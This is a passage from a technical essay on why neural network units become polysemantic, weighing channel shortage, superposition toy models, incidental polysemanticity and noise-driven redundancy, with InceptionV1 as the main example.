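with $\lambda$ set so that the capacities add up to $m$. Here is the result for four features with a kurtosis of 11, which corresponds to each being present in about one input in six:

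| Importance | 1 channel | 2 channels | 3 channels | 4 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 |

Widening the layer from one channel to two makes the sharing more even, and in that sense worse. The most important feature gets a dimension to itself, but the next two split the other dimension 65 to 35. A third channel nearly separates those two, but the least important feature, which the layer had not represented, then starts to share. The overlap disappears only when there are as many channels as features.

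Scherlis and colleagues also trained small networks, with six features and three hidden units, using three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and a smooth variant of ReLU. The results were broadly the same for all three. When features were common, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and fully representing it. When features were rare, there was a region in which they shared units. The result therefore doesn't depend on squaring, but it may depend on the features being independent, and features of photographs are not independent.

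### Sixteen channels in InceptionV1

The standard real example of a shortage is the 5×5 branch of module 3a, which reduces 192 channels to 16. Several later modules reduce their channels by a larger factor, according to the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published.

| Module | Channels in | After the 1×1 layer | 5×5 filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 192 | 16 | 32 | 12-fold |
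| 3b | 256 | 32 | 96 | 8-fold |
| 4a | 480 | 16 | 48 | 30-fold |
| 4c | 512 | 24 | 64 | 21-fold |
| 5a | 832 | 32 | 128 | 26-fold |

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) write in *Visualizing Weights* that InceptionV1's bottleneck layers are often polysemantic because they compress so much information. They had studied the network for a long time, and here they apply the shortage argument to these same channels. But they mention it only in passing, as a reason to skip over the bottleneck when tracing connections, and they give no count of mixed channels.

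The 12-fold reduction from 192 channels to 16 may overstate the shortage, because the 16 channels need to carry only what the 32 filters use, and those filters seem to use a narrow range of information. *Branch Specialization* (Voss and colleagues, 2021) reports that this branch mostly handles colour. All nine of the units in module 3a that distinguish colour from black and white are among these 32, out of 256 in the module. The probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a hundred million. In module 3b, all 30 of the curve-related units are in the 5×5 branch. If the 32 filters in 3a mainly use colour information, 16 channels could well be enough.

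It is also debatable whether those 16 channels are units in their own right. If we ignore the ReLU between the two layers, each 5×5 filter takes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are themselves weighted sums of the original 192 channels. The two layers then act as one layer of 5×5 filters in which a filter's 192 weights at every position in the window must be a mixture of the same 16 patterns. This is a low-rank factorisation, with a rank of at most 16.

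On that reading, the bottleneck limits how many different combinations of inputs the branch can use, but the individual channels have no special meaning. Replacing the 16 channels with 16 independent mixtures of them, and adjusting the 5×5 weights to compensate, would leave every output the same. Whether channel 7 responds to one feature or five would then depend on which of these equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

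The ReLU cuts off negative values in each channel separately, so swapping the channels for mixtures of themselves is no longer harmless, and it becomes meaningful to ask what a single channel responds to. It also loses information. *MobileNetV2* (2018) argues that a ReLU preserves everything about its input only if the input occupies few of the available dimensions, and recommends leaving the ReLU out of bottlenecks. However, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues found the ReLU helpful in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). When they split a large filter into two smaller layers, accuracy was 77.2% with a ReLU between them and 76.2% without, and they mention similar effects in the layers that reduce the number of channels.

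The accuracy of the low-rank reading probably depends on how often the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a channel is positive for nearly all images, its ReLU has almost no effect and the reading is accurate. Otherwise, multiplying the weights together can mislead. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of unit 345 in module 3b, a boundary detector. Fine texture can excite or inhibit it, depending on the context. The two effects cancel in the multiplied weights, so fine texture seems to have no influence.

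Finally, the number of channels understates how much information the branch can carry, because a 5×5 filter reads all 16 channels at 25 positions and so receives 400 numbers. By reading a single ambiguous channel at several positions, a later layer could tell a red wall from a grey edge. Szegedy and colleagues relied on a similar idea in 2015 when they hypothesised that reducing the channels before a spatial filter loses little because neighbouring positions are strongly correlated. They called the number of dimensions only "a rough estimate of information content".

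The extra room is limited, though, because the 1×1 filters use the same weights at every position. A perfectly uniform patch produces the same 16 numbers 25 times, and the repeats add no information. Neighbouring positions therefore help to separate features with different spatial shapes, such as walls and edges, but not one plain colour from another.

### What a shortage would predict

If a shortage of channels causes the mixing, wider layers should have less of it. The idea is an old one, and Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2015 that more channels at each position allow "more disentangled features", though they described their design principles as speculative. The capacity calculation suggests that mixing need not decline smoothly as layers widen, since new channels can go to features that the layer previously ignored, and those features may share dimensions when they first appear. Finding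 just as much mixing after adding a few channels would therefore be only weak evidence against the argument. The calculation also predicts that the most important features should be the first to get a dimension of their own, which would be worth checking separately from the total number of mixed units.

Mixing should also be worst in the layers that are narrowest relative to what the next layer needs. In InceptionV1, this prediction applies mainly to the reduction layers with 16 or 24 channels, and much less to the module outputs, which have 256 to 1,024 channels and include most of the units that people have studied. A filter that reads 16 mixed channels can still compute a single, unmixed feature. The layout of a bottleneck may matter as well as its width. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025)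 found that some designs lose far more accuracy than others when an added activation function suppresses interference.

The argument's strongest prediction is that mixing should vanish once the channels outnumber the useful features. This is nearly impossible to refute with photographs, because if mixed units appear in a very wide layer, a defender of the argument can reply that there must be more useful features than people thought. Experimenters can test the prediction properly only if they create the features themselves and so know how many there are. Even then, having enough channels guarantees only that there is room for the features' directions to be at right angles. Something else, such as the ReLU, has to align those directions with individual channels, and random initialization can leave two features on one unit while other units go unused.

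## The superposition account: sharing that depends on rarity

When a layer has too few channels, training can either drop features or make them share channels, and the theory of superposition is mainly an account of which happens. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, had long shown that a few measurements can be enough to rebuild a long list of numbers if most of the numbers are zero. Interpretability researchers speculated that neural networks rely on the same fact, and in September 2022 Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough to test this. They proposed that a real network behaves like a noisy copy of a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and most neurons are inactive at any moment.

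### The toy model

The model receives a list $x$ of $n$ features and compresses it into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$. Each feature is present with probability $p$ and then has a random strength between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is 0. The model has to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction $W_i$ of feature $i$, as in the capacity formula. To read feature $i$ back, the model takes the dot product of $h$ with that same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

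$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Suppose feature $i$ is the only one present, at full strength. The loss is then

$$I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2+\sum_{j\neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

plus a penalty for any absent feature with a positive bias, which the second part already includes. The first part is the error in reading feature $i$ itself. The second is interference, the false readings that feature $i$ causes for features that are absent. In a linear model, an overlap of −0.5 does as much harm as an overlap of +0.5. Here the ReLU turns a negative reading into zero, which is the right answer for an absent feature, so negative overlaps cost nothing. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, though it weakens the true readings too.

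This sharing works only if features usually occur one at a time. With 20 features each present in 1% of inputs, about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each feature is present in half of inputs, almost no input contains exactly one.

The trained models behaved accordingly. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a model trained on common features gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When the features were absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. In a larger model, with 20 features in five dimensions, the less important features began sharing dimensions first as features became rarer, and the most important ones did so last.

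Elhage and colleagues call the switch a phase change. In their simplest case, the model has one dimension for two features. It can represent only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions. As they varied the rarity and relative importance of the features, the best solution jumped from one of these options to another.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features fit into two dimensions most evenly at 120 degrees to each other:

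$$W_A = (1,\,0), \qquad W_B = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_C = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Every pair has a dot product of −0.5. With the biases at zero, the readings are as follows:

| Present | Before the ReLU (A, B, C) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

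The model recovers a single feature exactly, at any strength. When two features are present, it returns 0.5 for each. All three cancel, so the output is the same as when no features are present.

The 0.5 comes partly from the simple readout. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses this same arrangement for red, green and blue. If at most two of the three are present, each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour, so a better decoder could recover both strengths. With all three present, no decoder can recover the strengths, because different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds each of green and blue).

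We can calculate when sharing reduces error. If the features are independent, equally important and always at full strength when present, the triangle has an average squared error of $1.5p^2(1+p)$. Dropping one feature and guessing its average value gives an error of $p(1-p)$. Giving one feature its own dimension and storing the other two in opposite directions gives an error of $2p^2$.

| Chance that each feature is present | Triangle | Opposite pair | Drop one |
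|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.160 |
| 33.3% | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Of these three arrangements, the triangle is best when $p$ is below 1/3, and dropping a feature is best when $p$ is above 1/3. The number of features and the number of dimensions do not change between rows.

### From shared directions to mixed units

None of this need make any unit polysemantic. The middle layer of the toy model has no activation function, so turning all the directions by the same angle changes no output. It does change what the units respond to. Here are the weights of the triangle's two units, before and after a turn of 30 degrees:

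| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, original | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2, original | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Unit 1, turned | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| Unit 2, turned | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

In the original position, only A activates the first unit and only B activates the second, while the other features leave both units at or below zero. After the turn, either A or B activates the second unit, so it is polysemantic, although the features overlap as much as before. Units can also be polysemantic when features don't overlap at all, since features at right angles can still be spread across the same units.

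An activation function in the middle layer makes the individual units matter, as in InceptionV1's bottlenecks. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second model, with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. The triangle would fail in its original position because C makes both units negative, so the ReLU would set both to zero and erase C.

With this change, the best networks fitted three features into two units by a different method, a kind of binary code. Rounded to whole numbers, the weights are (1, 1) for A, (1, −1) for B and (−1, 1) for C. If the bias is −1 for reading A and zero for the other two, the code works like this at full strength:

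| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 1, 2, 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Unit 1 is a true either-or unit, activated by A or by B. It takes both units to tell which one is present.

The experiment used ten features of decreasing importance and five units. As the features became rarer, the best solutions changed like this:

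| Chance that each feature is present | Features kept | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | Each feature has its own unit |
| 20% to 50% | 6 | The top three have their own units and the next three share two |
| 15% | 7 | Two have their own units, and five share three units in a code with no simple description |
| 12% | 7 | One has its own unit and six share four |
| 5% to 8% | 8 | All five units are mixed |
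| 4% or less | 10 | Each feature corresponds to a pair of units |

At 12%, one of the four mixed units seems to separate important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature also uses two of the other three units, and each unimportant feature uses a single unit. In the last row, each of the ten features uses a different one of the ten possible pairs of five units, so every unit takes part in four features.

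These are the best of 1,000 training runs at each level of rarity. Elhage and colleagues say that typical runs were often similar, but a network is ordinarily trained only once. A more serious weakness is that the model doesn't need the ReLU in its middle layer, since its task is only to copy the list. When they allowed that layer to have biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the units above zero, where the ReLU has no effect. Filters in a real bottleneck have biases, so the same could happen there.

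### How this differs from a plain shortage

The last experiment holds the shortage fixed at ten features and five units, yet the fraction of mixed units still goes from none to all. In this account, a shortage is necessary for sharing, because a model with a dimension for every feature does best by keeping the features at right angles. But it isn't sufficient, because the surplus features either share dimensions or disappear depending on how rare they are.

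Shi and colleagues describe an exception in a calculation by Tom McGrath, published alongside the 2022 paper, for two features in one dimension with no bias. If both features are common and important, the best solution can give them equal positive weights, which makes an either-or unit without any rarity. The missing bias seems to be the main reason. Take two features that are always present, with equal importance and random strengths. Without a bias, dropping one feature gives an average loss of 1/3, while outputting the average of the two for both gives 1/12. With a bias, the model can output the dropped feature's average value, which also reduces the loss to 1/12, so sharing no longer has an advantage.

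The accounts also differ on what happens when a layer gets wider. If a plain shortage of channels causes mixing, adding channels should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and about 30 dimensions, and report that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the model keeps. Each feature still gets the same fraction of a dimension, often exactly half. So as long as useful features far outnumber channels, a wide layer could be as mixed as a narrow one. Enough widening must eventually reduce mixing, partly by definition, because their working definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular.

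The shortage argument treats channels as slots, and polysemanticity as two features in one slot. In superposition, a feature is a direction, usually spread over several units, and a unit is polysemantic when several of these directions have weight on it. Counting the meanings of single units is therefore a poor measure of how crowded the layer is.

The theory also predicts which features will share, which the shortage argument leaves open. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent two pairs of features in two dimensions. When the features in each pair were always present or absent together, they ended up at right angles, so they did not interfere with each other. When they were never present together, they pointed in opposite directions. If real networks follow the same pattern, polysemantic units should combine things that seldom appear in the same place, and different networks trained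 on the same photographs should tend to make similar combinations.

Results about directions may not carry over directly to units, though, because these models had no ReLU in the middle layer. In the binary code above, B and C point in opposite directions and interfere most when they occur together, but no unit responds to both. A and B share unit 1, and when they occur together, the readings are too strong for B but neither feature is lost.

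### Would red share with vertical edges?

A convolutional layer applies its filters at every position, so whether features can share a channel depends on how often they are present at a single position. Most positions in a photograph contain no vertical edge and no red, so colours and edges may still be candidates for sharing even though they are common in photographs and often appear together.

Suppose each feature is present at a fraction $p$ of positions, and both are present at a fraction $q$. By the same reasoning as for independent features, sharing one channel in opposite directions costs $2q$ and dropping one costs $p(1-p)$. Sharing is therefore better when

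$$\frac{q}{p} < \frac{1-p}{2}$$

The left side is the fraction of red positions that also contain a vertical edge. If red and vertical edges each occupy 5% of positions, sharing is better unless more than 47.5% of red positions also contain a vertical edge. Even if edges were twice as common inside red areas as elsewhere, the figure would be only about 10%. Broad features give the opposite result. If "some colour" and "some edge" are each present at half of all positions, sharing is better only if less than a quarter of the positions with some colour also contain an edge. If the two features were unrelated, half of those positions would contain one.

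So the theory permits red and vertical edges to share a channel, but it gives no particular reason to pair them. Many other pairs are possible, and some hardly ever coincide. A patch cannot be plain red and plain cyan at once, or have its light side on both the left and the right. Storing each of these pairs as opposites gives an ordinary colour-opponent or edge-opponent signal, which nobody would call polysemantic. Red and vertical edges coincide fairly often, so they would be better stored at right angles. They should also be among the last features to share, because many later detectors use them and the theory predicts that important features share last.

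Each position in a deeper layer covers a larger patch of the image, which is more likely to contain both a colour and an edge. The features that stay rare in deep layers are specific objects and parts of objects, so superposition is probably a better candidate explanation for mixtures of objects than for mixtures of colour and orientation.

Features that often occur together can still end up on one unit by another route. When Elhage and colleagues put three pairs of co-occurring features into two dimensions, partners sat side by side as long as each was present at most 5% of the time. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one by one, and all three had merged when each feature was present 25% to 50% of the time. A merged pair has a single direction, proportional to $a+b$, and the model no longer represents the difference between the two features. Applied to red and vertical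 edges, that would give a unit which responds to plain red and to a grey edge, just like the added filter. A shortage would cause the mixing, but the features would be common and occur together, which is nearly the opposite of what superposition requires.

Overlapping directions can help when features are correlated. If red makes an edge more likely, for example, then an edge signal triggered by red is partly correct. Shi and colleagues review 2026 work by Prieto and others in which overlapping directions for correlated features improve the reconstruction. Treating interference as pure noise therefore fits independent features better than it fits colours and edges in photographs.

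### What is now proved

In 2022 the evidence for the theory came mostly from trained toy models and from comparisons between a few hand-picked solutions. Since then, mathematicians have proved many results about when features in superposition can be recovered.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* keeps the readout $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$ but makes every feature either 0 or 1, and covers only whether the readout identifies which features are present. With $m$ dimensions and $n$ features, the readout succeeds with high probability even when on the order of $m/\log n$ features are present, if they are present at random and their directions are well spread. When all pairs of directions overlap equally, the readout succeeds for every possible combination only if fewer features are present, on the order of $\sqrt m$ (for 16 channels, $\sqrt m = 4$).

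A single linear readout that works for every combination of $k$ features present at once needs a width that grows roughly in proportion to $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs a width that grows only in proportion to $k$. Both widths grow with the logarithm of the total number of features, so a layer can store far more features than it has channels if few are present together. Shi and colleagues report similar results for other readouts. However, one convolutional layer cannot carry out the search for the sparsest explanation, and even the linear result assumes a well-designed arrangement of directions.

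Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) have since explained the shapes that appeared in the toy models. In *Spectral Superposition*, they proved that when features use up all of a toy model's capacity, the features must split into groups that do not interfere with each other, with the directions inside each group spread evenly through that group's dimensions. The triangle is one such group. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues also warn that shared dimensions are sometimes meaningful. A network may put the days of the week in one plane because they form a cycle, rather than to save space.

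These theorems show what a layer could do, but training may not find it. They also assume that each feature has a fixed direction, which is in dispute. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found that adding a single direction at different strengths pushes a language model towards four different tasks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation in InceptionV1.

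### Passing information on and computing with it

The toy model only stores its features and reads them back. A linear bottleneck does much the same, since it carries information from one side to the other. Most units in a network also have to compute something new, such as whether an image patch contains a curve, and superposition is much harder to sustain in those units.

The case against this account is clearest for transformers, the networks behind language models, because they carry information in one part and do much of their computing in another. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, while blocks of neurons called MLPs do much of the computing. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a well-trained transformer near its full capacity compresses features in something like superposition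 in the stream, but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Finally, VPD, a method for identifying the working parts of an MLP, finds fewer parts than there are neurons.

Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) give the noise argument some mathematical support in *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*. They work out how to run many small networks, which they call circuits, inside one larger network with too few neurons to give each circuit its own. If a layer only stores features, absent features contribute nothing, so all the noise comes from the few that are present. But an idle circuit's weights stay in the network. Signals from the active circuits leak into the idle ones, and some of that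 leaks back in the next layer. The noise therefore grows with the total number of circuits, including idle ones.

The same work also supplies the best reply to Linsefors's later argument, because the construction succeeds. It copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network and averages over the copies. Any two circuits share at most one neuron in a layer, and neurons from the same circuit never share, since they tend to be active together. This works if few circuits are active at once and idle circuits ignore small disturbances. For $T$ circuits of width $d$, of which $z$ are active, in a network of width $D$, the typical error relative to the signal is about

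$$\sqrt{\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

For a given error, the number of circuits can therefore grow with the square of the width, while the number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that also puts the ceiling for a certain family of logical tasks near the square of the width. Noise severely limits computation in superposition but doesn't rule it out.

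It is less clear whether training ever produces computation in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which takes two ReLU units per feature, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and found that units could share this work when features were sparse. But those networks had only one computing layer, and in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction the largest errors appear only from the second layer on. Another toy model seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the model's advantage to inputs that mix in the residual stream, and concluded that it probably doesn't compute in superposition. According to *Compressed Computation*, the known constructions generally need most weights to be zero, so researchers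 could also look for signs of such computation in a network's weights.

Evidence from language models doesn't settle the question either. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same moment in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One would expect this result whether or not neurons are in superposition, because under superposition the features that share a neuron are supposed to be ones that rarely occur together.

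These arguments do not transfer neatly to InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. Each module's output is both the result of a computation and the next module's only input. The closest equivalent to a layer that just passes information on is the 1×1 reduction inside a branch, such as the one with 16 channels in module 3a, but even that applies a ReLU. If Linsefors is right and her reasoning carries over, superposition is most likely in those reductions and less likely in the module outputs, where most of the well-known polysemantic units are.

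Computing in superposition also works worst in narrow layers. For circuits two neurons wide, with two active at a time and an allowed error of 0.3, the formula, which leaves out constant factors, gives a capacity of about 11,000 circuits in a layer of 1,000 neurons, compared with 500 if each circuit had its own neurons. In a layer of 16 neurons, it gives about three, fewer than the eight that would fit without sharing.

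## Why units can mix features when there is no shortage

Superposition requires more features than dimensions, but units can also mix features in a layer with more channels than features. The simplest way to produce such units is to rotate the feature directions away from the channel axes.

### Turned axes

Let $r$ run from −1 for cyan to 1 for red. Let $v$ run from −1 for a vertical edge with its light side on the left to 1 for one with its light side on the right. One unit computes $r + v$ and another computes $r - v$:

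| Present | $r + v$ | $r - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Edge, light on the right | 1 | −1 |
| Edge, light on the left | −1 | 1 |
| Red, and an edge with light on the right | 2 | 0 |

Red activates both units. One kind of edge also activates the first unit and the other kind activates the second, so both units look polysemantic. Yet the layer has lost no information, because half the sum of the two outputs is the colour value $r$ and half the difference is the edge value $v$. The directions for colour, (1, 1), and edges, (1, −1), are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1. Shi and colleagues use the same 45-degree rotation to explain why they define superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by what units respond to.

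The activation function normally pushes features onto single units, because it acts on each unit separately. Suppose $r$ and $v$ are never negative. A ReLU then has no effect on a unit for red or a unit for edges, but it sets $r - v$ to zero whenever the edge is stronger than the red. An edge alone then gives 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, so recovering the features from the sum and difference wrongly gives half an edge plus half a red. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning the architecture treats the units' axes differently from other directions. Bereska and Gavves point out that features in such a layer can line up with the units but need not. For example, a large enough bias would keep the input to the $r - v$ unit above zero, so the ReLU would have no effect.

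That bias keeps the unit active all the time, which matters in brains, where activity uses energy, and in networks trained with a penalty on activity. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when networks whose units are never negative and use little energy will represent one variable per unit. This depends on which combinations of the variables' values occur, and statistical independence is not the deciding factor.

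Mixing can reduce the bias that units need, even when there are as many units as features. In the table, two units represent two features, the signed $r$ and $v$. Separate units need a bias of 1 each to stay above zero. The mixed units are divided by $\sqrt2$ here so that they vary as much in total as separate units would. If every combination of colour and edge occurs, the mixed units need a bias of 1.41 each, more than separate units. But if strong colours never coincide with strong edges, so that $|r| + |v|$ is at most 1, the mixed units need a bias of only 0.71 each, less than separate units. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability methods, also lists correlations in natural data among the possible causes of mixing.

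Some computations even call for mixed units. The product of two numbers is a difference of two squares:

$$rv = \tfrac14\left[(r+v)^2 - (r-v)^2\right]$$

A network might measure the strength of red vertical edges by multiplying redness, $r$, by vertical edge strength, $v$. A ReLU cannot multiply, but several added together can approximate a square, and $rv = \frac{1}{4}[(r+v)^2 - (r-v)^2]$. The network might therefore compute $r+v$ and $r-v$ as intermediate steps. Anybody who tested those units with plain red patches and grey vertical edges would call them polysemantic.

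### Two features that start on the same unit

Training starts from random weights, and two features can end up on one unit because both happened to start with their largest weight there. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. Their forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates it in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

The autoencoder is much like the toy model of superposition, with three changes. It has at least as many hidden units $m$ as features $n$, it has no biases, and training adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total size of the hidden activity. Each training input contains exactly one feature at full strength. If $W_i$ lists the $m$ weights of feature $i$, the loss is

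$$L = \sum_i \left[\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert W_i\rVert_1\right]$$

The first part is zero when $W_i$ has length 1, so that the network recovers the feature at full strength. The second part penalises positive overlaps between features. The third part is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by a small number $\lambda$.

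Ignoring overlaps and constant factors, the size of each weight changes at the rate

$$\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)|W_{ik}| - \lambda$$

The upward push on each weight is proportional to the weight, while the downward push is the same for every weight, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. For most of training, the threshold above which weights grow is close to the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. With weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the threshold is about 0.61, so only the largest weight grows. The threshold rises as the small weights disappear, until a single unit represents the whole feature. The winner of this winner-take-all dynamic is most often the unit that started with the largest weight.

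Any two features have their largest starting weight on the same unit with probability $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If 16 features are each assigned at random to one of 64 units, the expected number of feature pairs that share a unit is 240/128, or about 1.9, even though giving every feature its own unit would leave 48 unused. As in the birthday problem, the chance of no sharing is low, at about 13%.

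Only about half of these collisions last. If the two features' weights on the shared unit have the same sign, the features overlap positively and interfere. The interference shrinks both weights, and one or both soon reach zero. A feature whose weight reaches zero then settles on another unit. If the signs are opposite, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so the features do not interfere. *Incidental polysemanticity* predicts roughly $n^2/4m$ polysemantic units, which is about one in the example with 16 features. (The 1.9 counts pairs, so three features on one unit would count as three.) In the experiment, which used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units, the number of polysemantic units fairly closely followed this formula, which gives 64 at the narrowest width and 4 at the widest.

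The mixing persists because separating the two features would not reduce the loss. The network already reads both back correctly, and a feature incurs the same L1 penalty on a shared unit as on an empty one. Moving a feature to an empty unit would also require a new weight to grow from zero, and the penalty pushes every small weight back toward zero.

Doubling the number of units in the layer only halves the expected number of mixed units, so a layer with 1,000 features would need about 250,000 units to bring that number down to one.

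It is doubtful how far this carries over to InceptionV1, for three reasons. First, the two features on a shared unit have opposite signs, and the model's hidden layer has no ReLU to erase the negative one. Second, the model uses an L1 penalty, which is uncommon in practice, in place of an activation function. Without the penalty, no set of axes would be special. Third, the features never occur together. One reader of the post predicted that mixing would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if they sometimes did, because two features with opposite signs cancel. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely coincide, which is reasonable for dogs and aeroplanes but less so for red and vertical edges.

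### Equally good solutions with different amounts of mixing

A different toy model avoids all three of these weaknesses. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used a hidden layer with a ReLU and features that occur independently, about eight at a time. The input is 64 numbers, each a random mixture of 512 features, and the network has to work out the strength of every feature. It does this with 1,024 hidden units, twice as many as there are features. (The input is short of dimensions, but the hidden layer has units to spare.)

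A unit's score was its strongest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its responses to all the features, with each feature activated alone. A unit counted as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999.

Networks trained at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit and five had two. At low rates, many units responded to a large fraction of the features. So mixing features did not help those networks perform better, and how much they mixed them depended on the details of training.

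The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, which block weak false signals from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore lowered all the biases by about 1 at the start of training, and found mostly monosemantic solutions at every learning rate. On a second task, computing absolute values, the more monosemantic networks also had lower loss, so on that task at least, the mixed solutions were worse ones that training had got stuck in.

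However, even the most monosemantic networks kept about 64 highly mixed units, as many as there are numbers in the input, and these made a useful adjustment to the output. Most of the polysemantic units also responded to the majority of features, unlike a unit that responds to red and vertical edges and little else. The model therefore shows that avoidable mixing exists, but it doesn't reproduce the kind people have described in image networks.

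### Mixing that protects against noise

Engineers often train networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. If a feature has only one unit, dropout sometimes erases it completely. Spreading the feature over several units protects it.

Suppose a layer must preserve two features, $r$ and $v$, which are never negative, even if any one of its units is erased. Storing two copies of each feature does this without mixing, but takes four units. Three are enough if they compute $r + 1$, $v + 1$ and $r + v + 1$. (The added 1 means that an output of zero indicates an erased unit.) If the first unit is erased, subtracting the second from the third gives $r$, and if the second is erased, subtracting the first from the third gives $v$. The third unit responds to either feature, so it is polysemantic even though the layer has more units than features.

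In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculate how much information such error correction can preserve. If a layer can carry information $C$ and dropout erases a fraction $D$ of the units in each of $N$ layers, a code without redundancy keeps about $C(1-D)^N$. A suitable redundant code can keep about $C(1-D)$ however many layers there are. With 20% dropout in each of ten layers, the code without redundancy keeps about 11% of $C$, while the redundant code can keep about 80%.

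This pressure works against superposition, because a layer that corrects errors carries less information than it could. According to Marshall and Kirchner, dropout damages a dense superposition code about as badly as it does a code with one unit per feature.

They also trained autoencoders on small photographs with dropout rates of up to 80%. For each layer, they measured how the variation in its activity was divided among independent patterns across the units. Higher dropout generally concentrated the variation in fewer patterns, which indicates redundancy. But a layer full of exact copies of monosemantic units would give the same result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that noise produces redundancy, but doesn't show whether the redundant units are polysemantic.

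Noise from dropout is also an unlikely cause of most of the mixed units in InceptionV1. The network uses dropout only in its classifiers, which turn its activity into scores for the 1,000 categories. In the main classifier, dropout erases 40% of the averaged outputs of the last module, 5b. That might affect the units in 5b, but dropout never acts directly on the 16 channels in module 3a.

### One direction, several regions

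The "polytope lens" describes how a unit with several meanings can still be unambiguous to later layers. In the ReLU version of the turned axes, red gives outputs of 1 and 1 and an edge gives 1 and 0, so the first unit's output is the same for both. A next-layer unit that adds the two outputs and subtracts 1 is on for red and off for the edge, so the two inputs lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

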